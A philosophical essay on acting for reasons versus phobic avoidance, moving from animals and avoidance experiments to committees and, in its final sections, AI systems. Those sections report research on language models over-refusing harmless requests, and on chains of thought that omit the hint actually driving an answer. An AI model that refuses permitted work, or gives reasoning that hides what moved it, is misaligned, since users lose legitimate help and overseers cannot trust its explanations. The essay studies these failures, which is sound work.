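A sheepdog called Moss once touched the electric fence at the bottom of her field. Since then she has always gone round by the gate, even when she is in a hurry. She seems to have a good reason, because the fence hurts. But she would still go round if the farmer had switched it off last month, much as Petra would still turn back from a footbridge with a net under it. Moss's avoidance is harder to interpret because, unlike Petra, she can't tell us what she expects to happen.

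Moss could not meet either of the main criteria for responsibility. Fingarette's essential relevance rests on norms that people share, and Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to recognise some moral reasons. This helps explain why nobody would blame her for leaving a lamb tangled in the wire. But like a small child, she could still have reasons without being open to blame.

A weaker criterion requires only that an animal's avoidance depend on what it has learned about the results. Moss would meet it if she went round because she expected the wire to hurt, and if she would stop once she learned that it no longer did. Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough for acting for a reason, and psychologists have found it hard to tell whether an animal meets even this criterion.

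### Reasons that work in only one setting

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003) that animals can have reasons for what they do even if they lack full conceptual abilities. Someone with those abilities can reuse the parts of one thought in thoughts about any other subject. *Making sense of animals* describes a monkey that can't do this, though Hurley claims only that such a monkey is possible. After seeing that A outranks B and B outranks C, it treats A as outranking C. But if it learned that tree A has more fruit than tree B, and B more than C, it might be unable to work out that A has more than C. It would have reasons in its social life that it couldn't use when looking for food, and Hurley calls these "islands of practical rationality".

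She sets two conditions for saying that a reason is the animal's own. One is that what the animal perceives must not determine what it does. It must be able to pursue one goal by different means and use one means for different goals. Moss seems to meet this condition. She goes through the gate both to reach the sheep and to get home for supper, and would presumably find another way if somebody shut it.

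The other condition is that the animal must be able to make a mistake. A thermostat also does different things in different circumstances to reach the same temperature. But if it heats an empty house all night, nothing about the thermostat itself determines whether this is the wrong means to one target or the right means to another. Hurley thinks animals are different because their control over what they do is more complex and because evolution has given their capacities functions, so there is something they are supposed to do. She admits she has no decisive argument for this, but she points out that having concepts doesn't obviously help. If a person draws the inference about rank but not the one about fruit, we could still ask whether he has misapplied a general rule or is following a narrower one.

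Her best example is a chimpanzee called Sheba, whom the psychologist Sarah Boysen studied. Sheba could point to either of two dishes of candies. The candies in the dish she pointed to went to another chimpanzee, and Sheba got the rest. She kept pointing to the larger pile, so she got the smaller one. Boysen, who had already taught Sheba the numerals 1 to 4, then replaced the candies with numerals. Sheba immediately began to choose the smaller number, which got her more candies. When Boysen put candies in the dishes again, Sheba went back to pointing to the larger pile.

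Hurley's interpretation is that the numerals made a reason available to Sheba that she could not use in front of the candies. A rival interpretation is that she had the reason all along but couldn't stop herself from pointing at the bigger pile. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, Hurley thinks Sheba's receptivity failed, whereas the rival view is that she had a failure of reactivity, like Webb's at the tunnel.

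A later experiment offers some support for Hurley. Boysen's group gave five chimpanzees a choice between a dish of candies and a dish with a numeral. Three did as well as they had with two numerals, one nearly always chose the candies, and one nearly always chose the numeral. If the sight of sweets overpowered them, they should have done worst on this task, because a numeral has no attraction to compete with the candies. The evidence is slender, and Hurley accepts that perhaps neither account fits every chimpanzee.

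The philosopher Kim Sterelny agrees with Hurley that there is a middle ground between full intentional agents and creatures that only respond to stimuli. But in *Charting control-space*, he doubts that everyday psychological concepts are the right ones for describing it. When we say that Moss avoids the fence for a reason, we may be applying a phrase meant for people to an ability that only partly resembles theirs.

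### Does a reason have to look like a reason?

Hans-Johann Glock argues in *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals* (2019) that higher animals act intelligently, intentionally and for reasons, although they have no language.

In the argument that Niederl (2021) sets out in *Practical Animal Reasoning*, an animal acts rather than merely reacts if the same stimulus can lead it to do different things and its picture of the world is separate from its desires. Leopard frogs supposedly fail this test because they snap at any black spot they see, hungry or not, while a dog that has learned to leave strangers alone passes. The dog may also have goals of its own and choose between them. Niederl's example is a dog that enjoys chasing both the cat and a tennis ball, and settles on the ball because people tell her off for chasing the cat. According to Glock, pursuing such a goal is already acting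 for a reason.

Glock then relies on the view that reasons are facts, not states of mind. If that is right, an animal can act in the light of a reason without thinking about its own mind. It only has to be aware of its surroundings. Moss can act in the light of the fact that the wire hurts without thinking "I believe that the wire hurts."

The obvious objection is that noticing a fact differs from seeing that it counts for or against something. Keil raised this in *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism* against an earlier version of Glock's argument, in which Glock said that an agent acts in the light of facts *as the agent sees them*. Keil replies that a fact becomes a reason only when somebody adopts it as one, and that animals cannot do this because they take no part in giving and asking for reasons. We can look at the fence and say that Moss's detour makes sense, but Keil thinks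 this is quite different from Moss deciding what counts in favor of the detour.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard makes a similar distinction. As Kohler (2021) explains her view, an animal can learn and can choose between means, such as two hiding places, but it cannot choose its ends and has no control over what makes either place worth choosing. Moss can choose the gate over the gap in the hedge, but on this view she cannot ask whether avoiding a moment's pain is worth being late to the sheep.

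Glock answers that people could not learn to reflect on their reasons unless they already had some. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that reflection has to come first. It works less well against Keil, who can say that before agents can reflect they only pursue goals, and that those goals become reasons only when the agents can consider them. Niederl thinks that Glock concedes too much, and argues from Glock's own account of concepts that some animals can understand reasons as reasons.

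This dispute is partly about which ability deserves the name. However that is settled, the ability Keil describes cannot be what separates reasoned from phobic avoidance. Webb can give excellent reasons for entering the tunnel he avoids. Moss cannot give reasons for anything, but her avoidance may follow what she knows about the fence more closely than his follows what he knows about the tunnel.

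### Dogs, pointing and unreliable people

Giacomo Melis and Susana Monsó have proposed a way to find out whether animals treat reasons as reasons. Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, explain it with an example. Amy says it is raining. If you look outside and see that it is dry, you have evidence that she is wrong. If instead you learn that Amy is unreliable, you have no new evidence about the rain, but less reason to rely on what she told you. To respond properly, you have to keep track of how well her word supports a belief. Melis and Monsó argue that an animal that could do the same would be treating evidence as evidence, and so reasons as reasons.

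In one experiment, a woman pointed to whichever of two containers held food, and dogs learned to follow her pointing. Then she sometimes pointed to the empty one. When she became reliable again, the dogs tended not to follow her, though they did tend to follow a new person. Perhaps the dogs had concluded that this woman could not be trusted.

Niederl and Virányi are sympathetic to the idea that the dogs thought the woman unreliable, but unconvinced. The dogs learned about her by following her to empty containers, which might simply have weakened the association between her pointing and food, and that would lead to the same behavior.

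Niederl and Virányi make the same complaint about an experiment with grapes. Chimpanzees saw a small grape and a large one go into boxes whose lenses reversed their apparent sizes. After some wrong choices, they learned to pick the grape that looked smaller. The chimpanzees may have understood that the grapes' apparent sizes were misleading, or they may have learned a rule to avoid the grape that looked bigger. Niederl and Virányi suggest studying animals that could learn from others that a source is unreliable, without having been misled by it themselves.

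Any animal that learns about a danger only through repeated painful experience may have learned a fact or may just have come to fear a place. Moss's single encounter with the fence could have had either effect.

### Concern without responsibility

Even if Moss can act for reasons of her own, it doesn't follow that any of them could be moral. Suppose her puppy is whimpering on the far side of the fence, and Moss, trembling, goes through to reach it. Few people would say that she did her duty, though most would say that she cared about the puppy.

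The philosopher Mark Rowlands (2012), in *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, calls a being a moral subject if moral considerations sometimes motivate it to act. He thinks they can do so through emotions with moral content, such as concern for another's suffering. A moral agent, by contrast, is also responsible for what it does. In an interview, IAI's *Animal Morality*, Rowlands says that some animals are moral subjects but none are responsible. He regards the medieval practice of trying animals in court as silly.

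Rowlands's middle category has drawn two criticisms. *Letting Animals Off the Hook* argues that if animals really act for moral reasons, we need to explain why they aren't responsible, but the distinctions we use to explain this may undermine most of the claim that they act for moral reasons. Ring, in *The Moral Agency of Animals*, says that Rowlands's moral subjects respond to moral reasons but do not act for them. Ring also thinks that some animals do more than respond, and that Rowlands wrongly denies them responsibility by confusing moral agency with a kind of autonomy that is only an ideal even for humans.

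Fischer and Ravizza's theory gives Rowlands a possible way out of the dilemma. Moss might respond to her puppy's distress but not to promises, fairness or the distress of the neighbour's cat. She would then have a moral motive without the wide and understandable pattern of recognition that the theory requires for responsibility. Recognising so few other moral reasons would not weaken her concern for the puppy.

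It also affects whether an animal could be a coward. A coward fails to do something he *ought* to do, and Moss's concern for the puppy does not require any idea of what she ought to do. If she had stayed on her own side of the wire, we might therefore call her timid rather than cowardly. Frightened animals may behave like Webb or Doyle, but they don't share Doyle's fault.

### The dogs that kept jumping

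Experiments on avoidance can seem to show that animals are very bad at responding to reasons. In 1953 the psychologists Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne described training dogs in a box with a barrier across the middle. The light on the dog's side went out, and ten seconds later a strong shock came through the floor. The dog could escape by jumping over the barrier. After a few shocks, most dogs began to jump before the ten seconds were up and so avoided the shock.

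Solomon, Wynne and their colleague Leon Kamin then switched off the shock. Many dogs were still jumping after 200 trials without it, and they tended to jump sooner as time went on. People have compared the dogs to phobics ever since, because they kept avoiding a danger that no longer existed.

But a dog that always jumps within ten seconds never finds out what would have happened if it had stayed. Martin Seligman and James Johnston made this point in a 1973 theory, in which the dog expects a shock if it stays and no shock if it jumps. Its 200 safe landings confirm the second expectation and don't contradict the first. A man who locks his front door every night and has never had a burglar is in the same position, and nobody thinks he should stop locking it. Jumping also takes little effort compared with the pain of a severe shock, so even a dog that had begun to have doubts would have had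 little to gain by testing them.

Persistence therefore shows very little by itself. We need to know what the animal does after it has had a chance to learn that the danger is gone. Solomon, Kamin and Wynne tried to give the dogs that chance by putting a sheet of glass above the barrier on some trials, so that a dog had to stay and discover that no shock came. With other dogs, they electrified the side the dog was jumping to, but some kept jumping into the shock. Neither method worked well alone, though the two together usually stopped the jumping.

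Those dogs are much better evidence of unresponsiveness, because their jumping now brought on the shocks it had once prevented. Hurley describes a similar case in which a rat that has learned that food arrives in a certain place keeps approaching that place even when approaching it stops the food from coming. The dogs' case is less clear, since a terrified dog might not have worked out which side was now dangerous. It had received its first shocks on the side where the light went out, and it had never had a calm moment to compare the two sides.

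### Making an outcome worthless

Psychologists have a better test, called outcome devaluation, which they developed mainly with rats and food. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for sugar. She then takes the lever away and makes the sugar unpleasant, for example by giving the rat something that makes it sick after it eats sugar. Later she brings the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces sugar. If it did, the rat might stop merely because each press now had a nasty result. Without any sugar, the rat can rely only on what it learned before, which is that pressing brings sugar and that sugar is now bad.

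If the rat presses the lever less than rats that still like the sugar, psychologists call its pressing goal-directed, because it depends on what the rat expects to get and how much it now wants the sugar. If the rat presses as often as the others, they call the pressing habitual, because the sight of the lever triggers it regardless of how much the rat wants the sugar.

Hurley draws on Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson, who hold that an intentional action must depend both on the animal's goals and on what it has learned about how to reach them. In their evidence, rats that had learned to dislike sugar immediately stopped approaching the place where it arrived, but kept pressing the lever until they had tasted the sugar again. So the same rat seems to know that it no longer likes sugar if we judge by its approach, but not if we judge by its lever pressing. Yet rats keep approaching even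 when doing so prevents the food from coming, whereas they press less once pressing stops producing food. Hurley concludes that flexibility isn't all or nothing. Sterelny might reasonably add that "wants sugar" doesn't describe such a rat very well.

Avoidance is harder to test, because its outcome is that nothing happens. To make safety worthless, an experimenter has to make the danger less bad. In 1979 Hendersen and Graham trained rats in a warm place to avoid a source of heat, then tested them in the cold, where heat should have been welcome. The rats gave up avoiding it faster if they had already felt the heat while they were cold. Like the rats with the lever, they apparently needed to experience the outcome's new value before it could affect what they did.

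In a 2014 study, Fernando and colleagues trained rats to press a lever to put off shocks to their feet. They then removed the lever and gave some rats shocks under morphine, which presumably made the shocks less unpleasant. Other rats had both the shocks and the morphine, but at separate times. When the lever came back and there were no more shocks, the rats that had been shocked under morphine pressed less than the others. Their earlier pressing therefore depended on how bad they took the shock to be, and was not just a reflex set off by the box they were in.

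The farmer could try a gentler test with Moss. Suppose Moss spends a month on another farm, where the wire gives only a faint tingle, and brushes against it many times. If she comes home and walks straight through her own fence, she used to go round because of what she expected the wire to do. If she still goes round, she may have a habit, or she may have noticed that the two fences look different and reasonably still expect a shock from her own. A failed devaluation test shows a habit only if the animal has learned that the particular outcome it is avoiding is no longer unpleasant.

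### When people keep avoiding a harmless thing

People can say what they expect, so experiments on them can resolve some of these doubts. In 2014, Claire Gillan and colleagues published the best-known study of human avoidance habits, comparing 25 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder to 25 people without it. Signals on a screen warned of an electric shock to one wrist or the other, which participants could prevent by pressing the correct foot pedal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode from one wrist, so the signal for that wrist no longer predicted a shock.

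Both groups could hold back the unnecessary presses after brief training, but after much longer training the patients kept pressing for the disconnected wrist more than the others did. The groups did not differ in how well they knew which signal went with which shock, how much they said they expected a shock after the test, or their skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal. The unnecessary presses were associated with an urge to press. Gillan and colleagues reported a similar result in 2015 in a brain-scanner study of 37 patients and 33 other people.

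This looks much like acting against one's better judgement. If the patients knew as well as anyone else that the wire was disconnected, their extra presses did not come from a false belief. The result also fits Rotter's finding that patients who saw their behaviour as irrational did not feel more in control of it.

It is less certain that long training had turned the presses into habits. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues, including Gillan, reported five failed attempts to produce habits in healthy people through more practice. Two used versions of an avoidance task, and two others were attempts to replicate the only earlier study that had found such an effect. These failures weaken the habit explanation for the difference between patients and other people, though they do not contradict the difference itself. The patients might have been worse at using what they knew, whether or not they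 had formed stronger habits. They may also have been more cautious. Pressing a pedal takes almost no effort, so someone who is nearly sure that a wire is dead might press the pedal anyway.

Obsessive-compulsive disorder is also not a phobia. A patient pressing a pedal for the five-hundredth time is in a different state from Webb at the entrance to the tunnel. Practice can't be what stopped Webb, who had perhaps never been ordered into a tunnel before.

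### The phobic who plans a detour

The difference between reasoned and phobic avoidance is not the same as the difference between goal-directed and habitual avoidance. Some phobic avoidance is habitual, as when a person has turned away from dogs so often that she now crosses the road before she has thought about it. But many people with phobias put a great deal of thought into avoiding things.

Suppose Petra is planning a walking holiday. She studies maps to find every footbridge, calls a hostel to ask about a stream, and adds eleven miles to the route to avoid a gorge. If she hears that the council has replaced a bridge with a tunnel, she switches to the shorter path. Her avoidance is deliberate, as flexible as Moss's, and far more intelligent, but it is still phobic because she believes the bridges are safe.

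The devaluation test can describe Petra's case if we specify which outcome we devalue. A net under the bridge would make falling much less terrible, but she would still refuse to cross. Her avoidance is insensitive to this change because she has already dismissed the danger of falling. But suppose a drug took away her panic, and she tried it on a few low bridges and found that it worked. She might then abandon her route and walk across the gorge. Her avoidance is goal-directed with respect to panic, because it serves her aim of not panicking.

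This also complicates the animal experiments. Morphine may have made the rats' shocks less painful, less frightening or both. If it worked by reducing fear, the rats that later pressed less may have been more like Petra on her drug than like someone who has learned that a bridge is safe. A rat cannot tell us whether it was avoiding pain or fear, and the two may not be distinct for a rat.

Habits can also be reasonable. A man who steps over a broken stair every morning may keep doing so for a week after the carpenter has mended it. He isn't afraid of the stair, and he will stop as soon as somebody mentions the repair. His habit fails the devaluation test during that week, but over a longer period he responds to reasons as well as anyone. Most of what a good driver does at a junction is habit of this kind, and we hold her responsible for it.

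So habit is at most one way that avoidance can stop depending on what someone knows. A phobia is better defined by fear that persists when the reasons are against it, and an animal can meet part of that definition. The farmer might switch off the fence and lead Moss across the wire every day for a month. If Moss still trembles and pulls towards the gate, her fear has persisted even though she has had the chance to learn that the wire is harmless. But she has not judged that she ought to cross, so her fear does not override a judgement, whereas Petra's does when she stands at the bridge telling herself not to be so silly.

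## Do the criteria apply to organisations and AI systems?

Moss can be afraid of a fence, but she cannot judge that she ought to go through it. A town council can judge what it ought to do, by voting, but it cannot panic. If a council or a computer program fails to do what the reasons favour, we have to explain the failure by something other than fear.

### A committee with a view of its own

Suppose the council has put three people in charge of the footbridge over the gorge. Their rule is to close the bridge if the cable is worn and people cross in high winds. Anwar believes both conditions hold, so he would close it. Beth believes the cable is worn but nobody crosses in high winds. Colin believes people cross in high winds but the cable is sound. So Beth and Colin would keep the bridge open.

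If the three of them vote on whether to close the bridge, it stays open by two votes to one. But a majority believes the cable is worn, and a majority believes people cross in high winds, so leaving the bridge open would break the committee's own rule. If they vote on each of those two claims and then apply the rule, the bridge closes, although most of them would have left it open.

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use puzzles like this to argue that a group's judgements can differ from those of its members. They had proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can guarantee complete and consistent judgements on connected questions if it lets members hold any consistent set of opinions, counts every member equally and settles every question in the same way. To guarantee consistency, a group must relax one of these requirements, as the committee does when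 it votes on the facts and applies its rule to decide about the bridge.

The committee can then respond to a reason even when no member changes their mind about what to do. Suppose an engineer convinces Beth that the cable is sound. Only Anwar now believes it is worn, so the committee reopens the bridge. But Anwar would still close it, and Beth and Colin would still keep it open.

List and Pettit hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that the responsibility of such a group does not reduce to that of its members. He thinks this supports making companies liable in civil and even criminal law. It could also fill some "responsibility gaps", in which a group causes harm but its members are not individually responsible for enough of it.

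One objection is that only the members respond to anything. Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account, based on the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, in which individuals synchronise their intentions. Someone who prefers the second account can say that Beth responded to the engineer, that all three members responded to the reasons for keeping to their rule, and that there was no additional group agent to respond to anything.

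That is true, but it does not make the committee's judgement redundant. Most of the members did not want to close the bridge, so their individual wishes cannot explain why it closed. Similarly, we say that Carl responds to broken ankles even though his nerve cells do not. The comparison is imperfect because Beth, unlike a nerve cell, can think about the rule and refuse to follow it. A group's responsiveness therefore depends on its members continuing to cooperate, and they may share the blame for what it does.

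Organisations can also recognise a reason and fail to act on it. Suppose the committee votes to replace the cable, but its order goes to a department that the council abolished last year. Here reactivity fails while receptivity is intact, as with Petra, although nobody is frightened. We would be less inclined to excuse the council than Petra, because it could have checked where its orders went, and redirecting an order is usually easier than getting rid of a phobia.

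### From groups to machines

List (2021) extends the argument to AI. Like companies, AI systems can pursue goals and affect people without being human. He tentatively concludes that they too could be responsible moral agents under certain conditions. He considers it very hypothetical that they might become conscious and so deserve a stronger moral status.

List also proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or somebody has agreed to take on liability for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects to both options. It argues that the demand for moral AI is too onerous, because meeting it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. It also argues that liability agreements can fill the gaps only if we have independent grounds for holding the group that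 signs them responsible.

The analogy between companies and AI has a weak point. The committee's members, Anwar, Beth and Colin, already understand why a snapped cable matters, so its procedure only has to combine their answers. An AI system has no members to supply this understanding, so either the system must recognise such reasons itself or people must do it on the system's behalf.

### Machines that follow other people's reasons

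In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed the idea of having people supply the reasons. They were responding to a debate about autonomous weapons in which many people had called for "meaningful human control" without defining it precisely. They based their account on Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control.

They set two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, designers must make it possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system.

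Suppose the sergeant sends a wheeled robot through the tunnel in Webb's place. If a wounded man is lying on the track, the sergeant would want the robot to stop, so the tracking condition requires it to stop. Its own sensors could stop it, or a soldier watching a screen could press a button. A robot that drove over the man would fail the condition. So would one that turned back whenever the tunnel was dim, because the sergeant has no reason to want that.

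The second robot would behave much like Webb, but we would have no reason to ask whether it was a coward. The reasons for carrying the radio belong to the sergeant and the platoon, and the tracking condition concerns how well the whole system of soldiers and machines responds to those reasons. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven can therefore take the idea of responsiveness from a theory of responsible agents and apply it to a system that includes a machine without implying that the machine is an agent.

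The fact that there are reasons for something to do things also doesn't show that it is an agent. Watkins (2024), in *Reasons for Non-Agents*, argues that there are reasons for a smoke detector to sound when there is smoke, and for a Venus flytrap to close around its prey. If that is right, there was a reason for the robot to stop for the wounded man, but we still don't know whether it could act for a reason.

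### Whether language models respond to reasons

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are harder to classify than the robot because they produce text about reasons. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing, then to give useful and acceptable answers. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps on their moral agency. One holds that an AI system could have the necessary capacities if its organisation were complex enough. The other holds that current systems lack something essential, such as consciousness or the ability to act *for* reasons rather than merely in accordance with them.

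In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that current models already show some reasons-responsiveness. Their developers want them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. Sekatskaya compares this to being asked for an opinion of a friend's mediocre novel, when one cannot be both a wholly honest critic and a helpful friend. No exact algorithm could settle such cases, so a model has to track what its users want. Sekatskaya asks why a model that can respond to its users' reasons could not also respond to its own.

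This argument relies on weak responsiveness, a standard Fischer and Ravizza rejected as too lenient. They require an understandable pattern of recognising reasons. A language model might show such a pattern, but a few well-judged compromises would not establish that it does. Following a user's reasons doesn't show that the model has reasons of its own, since the tracking condition requires the same of the sergeant's robot.

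*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues for the opposite conclusion. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and then picks one, partly at random. Keshet denies that this randomness amounts to choice, because being unpredictable does not make anyone the author of an action. Some systems generate several lines of reasoning and keep the most common answer, but he regards this too as statistical selection. He also considers the objection that Fischer and Ravizza require only a mechanism that responds to reasons, and replies that language models do not evaluate reasons, recognise them as reasons or endorse their outputs as commitments.

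Describing a system's computation cannot by itself settle whether the system responds to reasons. We could describe Carl's retreat from the bridge as a series of nerve signals without mentioning his friend's ankle, but Carl would still have taken the ankle into account. Keshet would answer that Carl's thoughts are about the ankle in their own right, whereas a model's words, like a thermometer reading, are about something only because people interpret them. This dispute is about meaning, and testing how a system's behaviour changes will not resolve it.

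He also says that a model may produce the claim that people ought to keep their promises and later produce a justification for breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two. This point is easier to test. If the model's answers about promises varied with irrelevant details, it would lack the understandable pattern that moderate responsiveness requires. But people also think that some promises should be kept and others broken, so we would need to know what made the answers differ.

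In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. An agent must notice what is morally relevant, treat it as counting for or against an action, and change its decision when the reasons change. Semler's example is a man who can get home faster by a path where he would injure a bystander. He notices that somebody would get hurt, counts this against the shorter path, and would take that path if nobody were on it.

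Semler argues that none of these abilities requires consciousness. An agent that has never felt pain could still learn from a description that someone is in pain. Some philosophers object that a moral agent must feel the pull of reasons, but Semler replies that people sometimes decide by detached reasoning, and that feelings can also mislead them. Petra's fear is one example. Semler claims only that a moral agent without consciousness is possible, not that any existing AI system is one.

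### Responding, imitating and being responsible

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she plans to spend her savings on printing her novel, and it advises her to revise the book first. The chatbot responds to a reason, at least in a thin sense, if its advice depends on the savings. In that case, it would have given different advice if she had only wanted to read the book to her grandchildren, but the same advice if she had typed her question in capitals. It merely imitates responding to a reason if it would have told anyone to revise, and mentions her savings only because such advice usually mentions money.

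Many tests of models cannot detect this difference. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise existing evaluations for focusing mainly on whether models match human judgements about carefully prepared cases. The University of Alabama at Birmingham reports that the philosopher Josh May and researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere similarly argue in *Nature* that current tests do not prove moral competence.

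Models have done worse on more demanding tests. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, found that several models were worse than people at picking out morally relevant features from irrelevant details. This is a weakness in receptivity, and a test that mentions only the relevant details will miss it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) studied the moral explanations of 13 models. Some gave explanations typical of an advanced stage of moral development while making choices typical of an earlier one. The paper hypothesises that this is "moral ventriloquism", in which models have picked up the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself.

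Responding to the woman's savings would not be enough to make a chatbot responsible for its advice. Fischer and Ravizza also require a responsible agent to accept that it is a fair target for resentment. A model can easily print a sentence accepting this, but that doesn't show that it has accepted anything. *The Testimony Gap* (2025) notes that most people who have considered the question conclude that machines cannot be moral agents, so a human must be responsible for acting on their outputs.

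### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Language models sometimes refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. This is the AI behaviour that looks most like Petra's retreat from a safe bridge. The comparison with phobia comes from applying the reasons-responsiveness criterion and is not a finding of the researchers who measure these refusals.

*XSTest* (2023) introduced an early test for the problem. The test has 250 safe questions, 25 of each of ten types, and 200 clearly unsafe ones made by slightly editing the safe ones. For example, one safe question is about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, and its unsafe counterpart is about how to kill a person. A model that answers both is dangerous, and one that refuses both is probably reacting to the word "kill". Putting a net under the footbridge tests Carl and Petra in a similar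 way, because it changes something that matters and leaves almost everything else the same.

Recent models do well on this test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they consistently refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the XSTest prompts. But they consistently refused 15.2% to 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts designed to look more suspicious. The models may have learned to handle the older kind of example without learning in general to tell a real danger from an apparent one.

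Some apparent refusals come from a separate program that blocks a request before the model responds. On another set of deceptively worded prompts, such a filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model wrote a refusal to a further 6.2%, so nearly three quarters of the apparent refusals came from the filter. Those blocks are no more evidence of how the model responds to reasons than a locked gate at the bridge would be evidence of how Petra does. Separating the processes inside the model is much harder. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* points out that it is unclear how to identify the mechanisms behind an AI system's actions or how to decide whether they are sensitive enough to reasons.

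*RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research questions of varying risk. The models refused 20.0% of the questions written as legitimate research requests, but on average they refused more often as the risk rose, so their refusals did depend on the danger, if imperfectly. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which refused borderline questions slightly less often than harmless ones (51.9% compared with 57.9%).

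Models also tend to refuse when a rule does not deserve obedience. *Blind Refusal* (2026) collected requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception. The models gave usable help 24.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% in control cases, so whether the rule deserved obedience made some difference to their responses. They still refused 59.6% of the requests that posed no separate safety risk. Some of the unhelpful replies offered sympathy. Sympathising with someone over an unfair rule without helping them looks more like Petra's behaviour than a flat refusal does.

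Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, describes asking two AI assistants to find people who had sought advice online about evading such rules. OpenAI's Codex refused. Anthropic's Claude was reluctant, explained why, and dropped its objections once he had answered them. This is one user's experience, but it illustrates why we can learn more about a refusal by removing the supposed danger and asking again than by counting how often the system refuses.

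Developers have tried to make refusals more sensitive to reasons by training models to reason about a written policy. In 2024, OpenAI researchers described deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to recall and think through the text of its safety rules before it answers. They reported that models trained this way were both harder to trick into giving harmful answers and less likely to refuse harmless requests. This suggests that the method can help, but the high refusal rate of GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, suggests that it has not solved the problem.

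It is also unclear which part of such training makes it effective. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on refusals that contain both a statement of refusal and a rationale with models trained on the rationale alone. Its human evaluators counted an answer as a refusal if it seemed helpful but withheld the main information the user wanted. Without that rule, a model could appear to improve just by becoming more polite.

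### Cautious rules

A model can refuse a harmless question without any fear, which is the most obvious difference from a phobia. A refusal may also follow a sensible rule. For example, a pharmacist who never sells a certain drug without a prescription will turn away many honest customers. But she cannot tell them from the dishonest ones, and one mistake might kill somebody, so the rule can be right even though it gives the wrong result in most cases.

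A developer might train a model to refuse a whole class of biology questions for the same reason. The model would then refuse whether or not a particular student was harmless, but the developer could still be responding to reasons in keeping the rule. To find out, we would have to ask whether the developer would relax it after learning that the information was already in every textbook. Petra has no such rule. She thinks she should cross this bridge today, and she would not advise anyone else to turn back.

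A model may also have misclassified the question. If nothing in it distinguishes stopping a program from killing an animal, it is more like a man who sincerely expects the bridge to collapse than like Petra. Knowing whether the reasons a model gives for refusing actually caused the refusal would help determine which explanation is right.

### Stated reasons and the reasons that moved the model

Many models write out a "chain of thought", a series of steps that leads up to the answer, but these steps can misrepresent the model's reasons. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a common case. Researchers add a misleading hint to a question, and the model changes its answer to match, but its chain of thought stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. Carl would be doing something similar if he turned back because he was afraid and then talked only about his promise to be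 home by six.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) holds that an explanation is faithful only if it correctly describes the causes of the answer. This standard is demanding because an explanation can be accurate in everything it states and still leave out the decisive factor. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews several ways of testing faithfulness, reports that the influence of the written steps on the answer varies substantially between tasks.

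The evidence on whether written reasoning is faithful is mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which the reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to solve the problem, but also evidence that models often keep producing steps long after they have settled on an answer. A chain of thought is therefore probably better evidence about a long calculation than about a refusal the model could have produced without any reasoning.

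*Position* (2026) describes a more direct test. Researchers change the factors listed as decisive in a model's explanation and check whether its answer changes as the explanation implies. Passing is some evidence that the answer depends on those factors. But *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that only a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs can have reasons of the relevant kind, and that opaque AI models do not meet this condition. On that view, even a perfectly accurate account of a model's refusal would describe its causes, not the model's reasons.

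Suppose a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process and writes that it cannot help anyone hurt an animal. If it answers once we tell it that Python is a programming language, its explanation was probably accurate, and the fault lay in receptivity. If it agrees that no animal is involved and still refuses, it looks more like Petra, although its agreement might be no more than fluent text. We could check by asking how to *stop* a Python process. If it readily answers that question but still refuses the original one, the word "kill" is causing the refusal, rather than any danger to animals.
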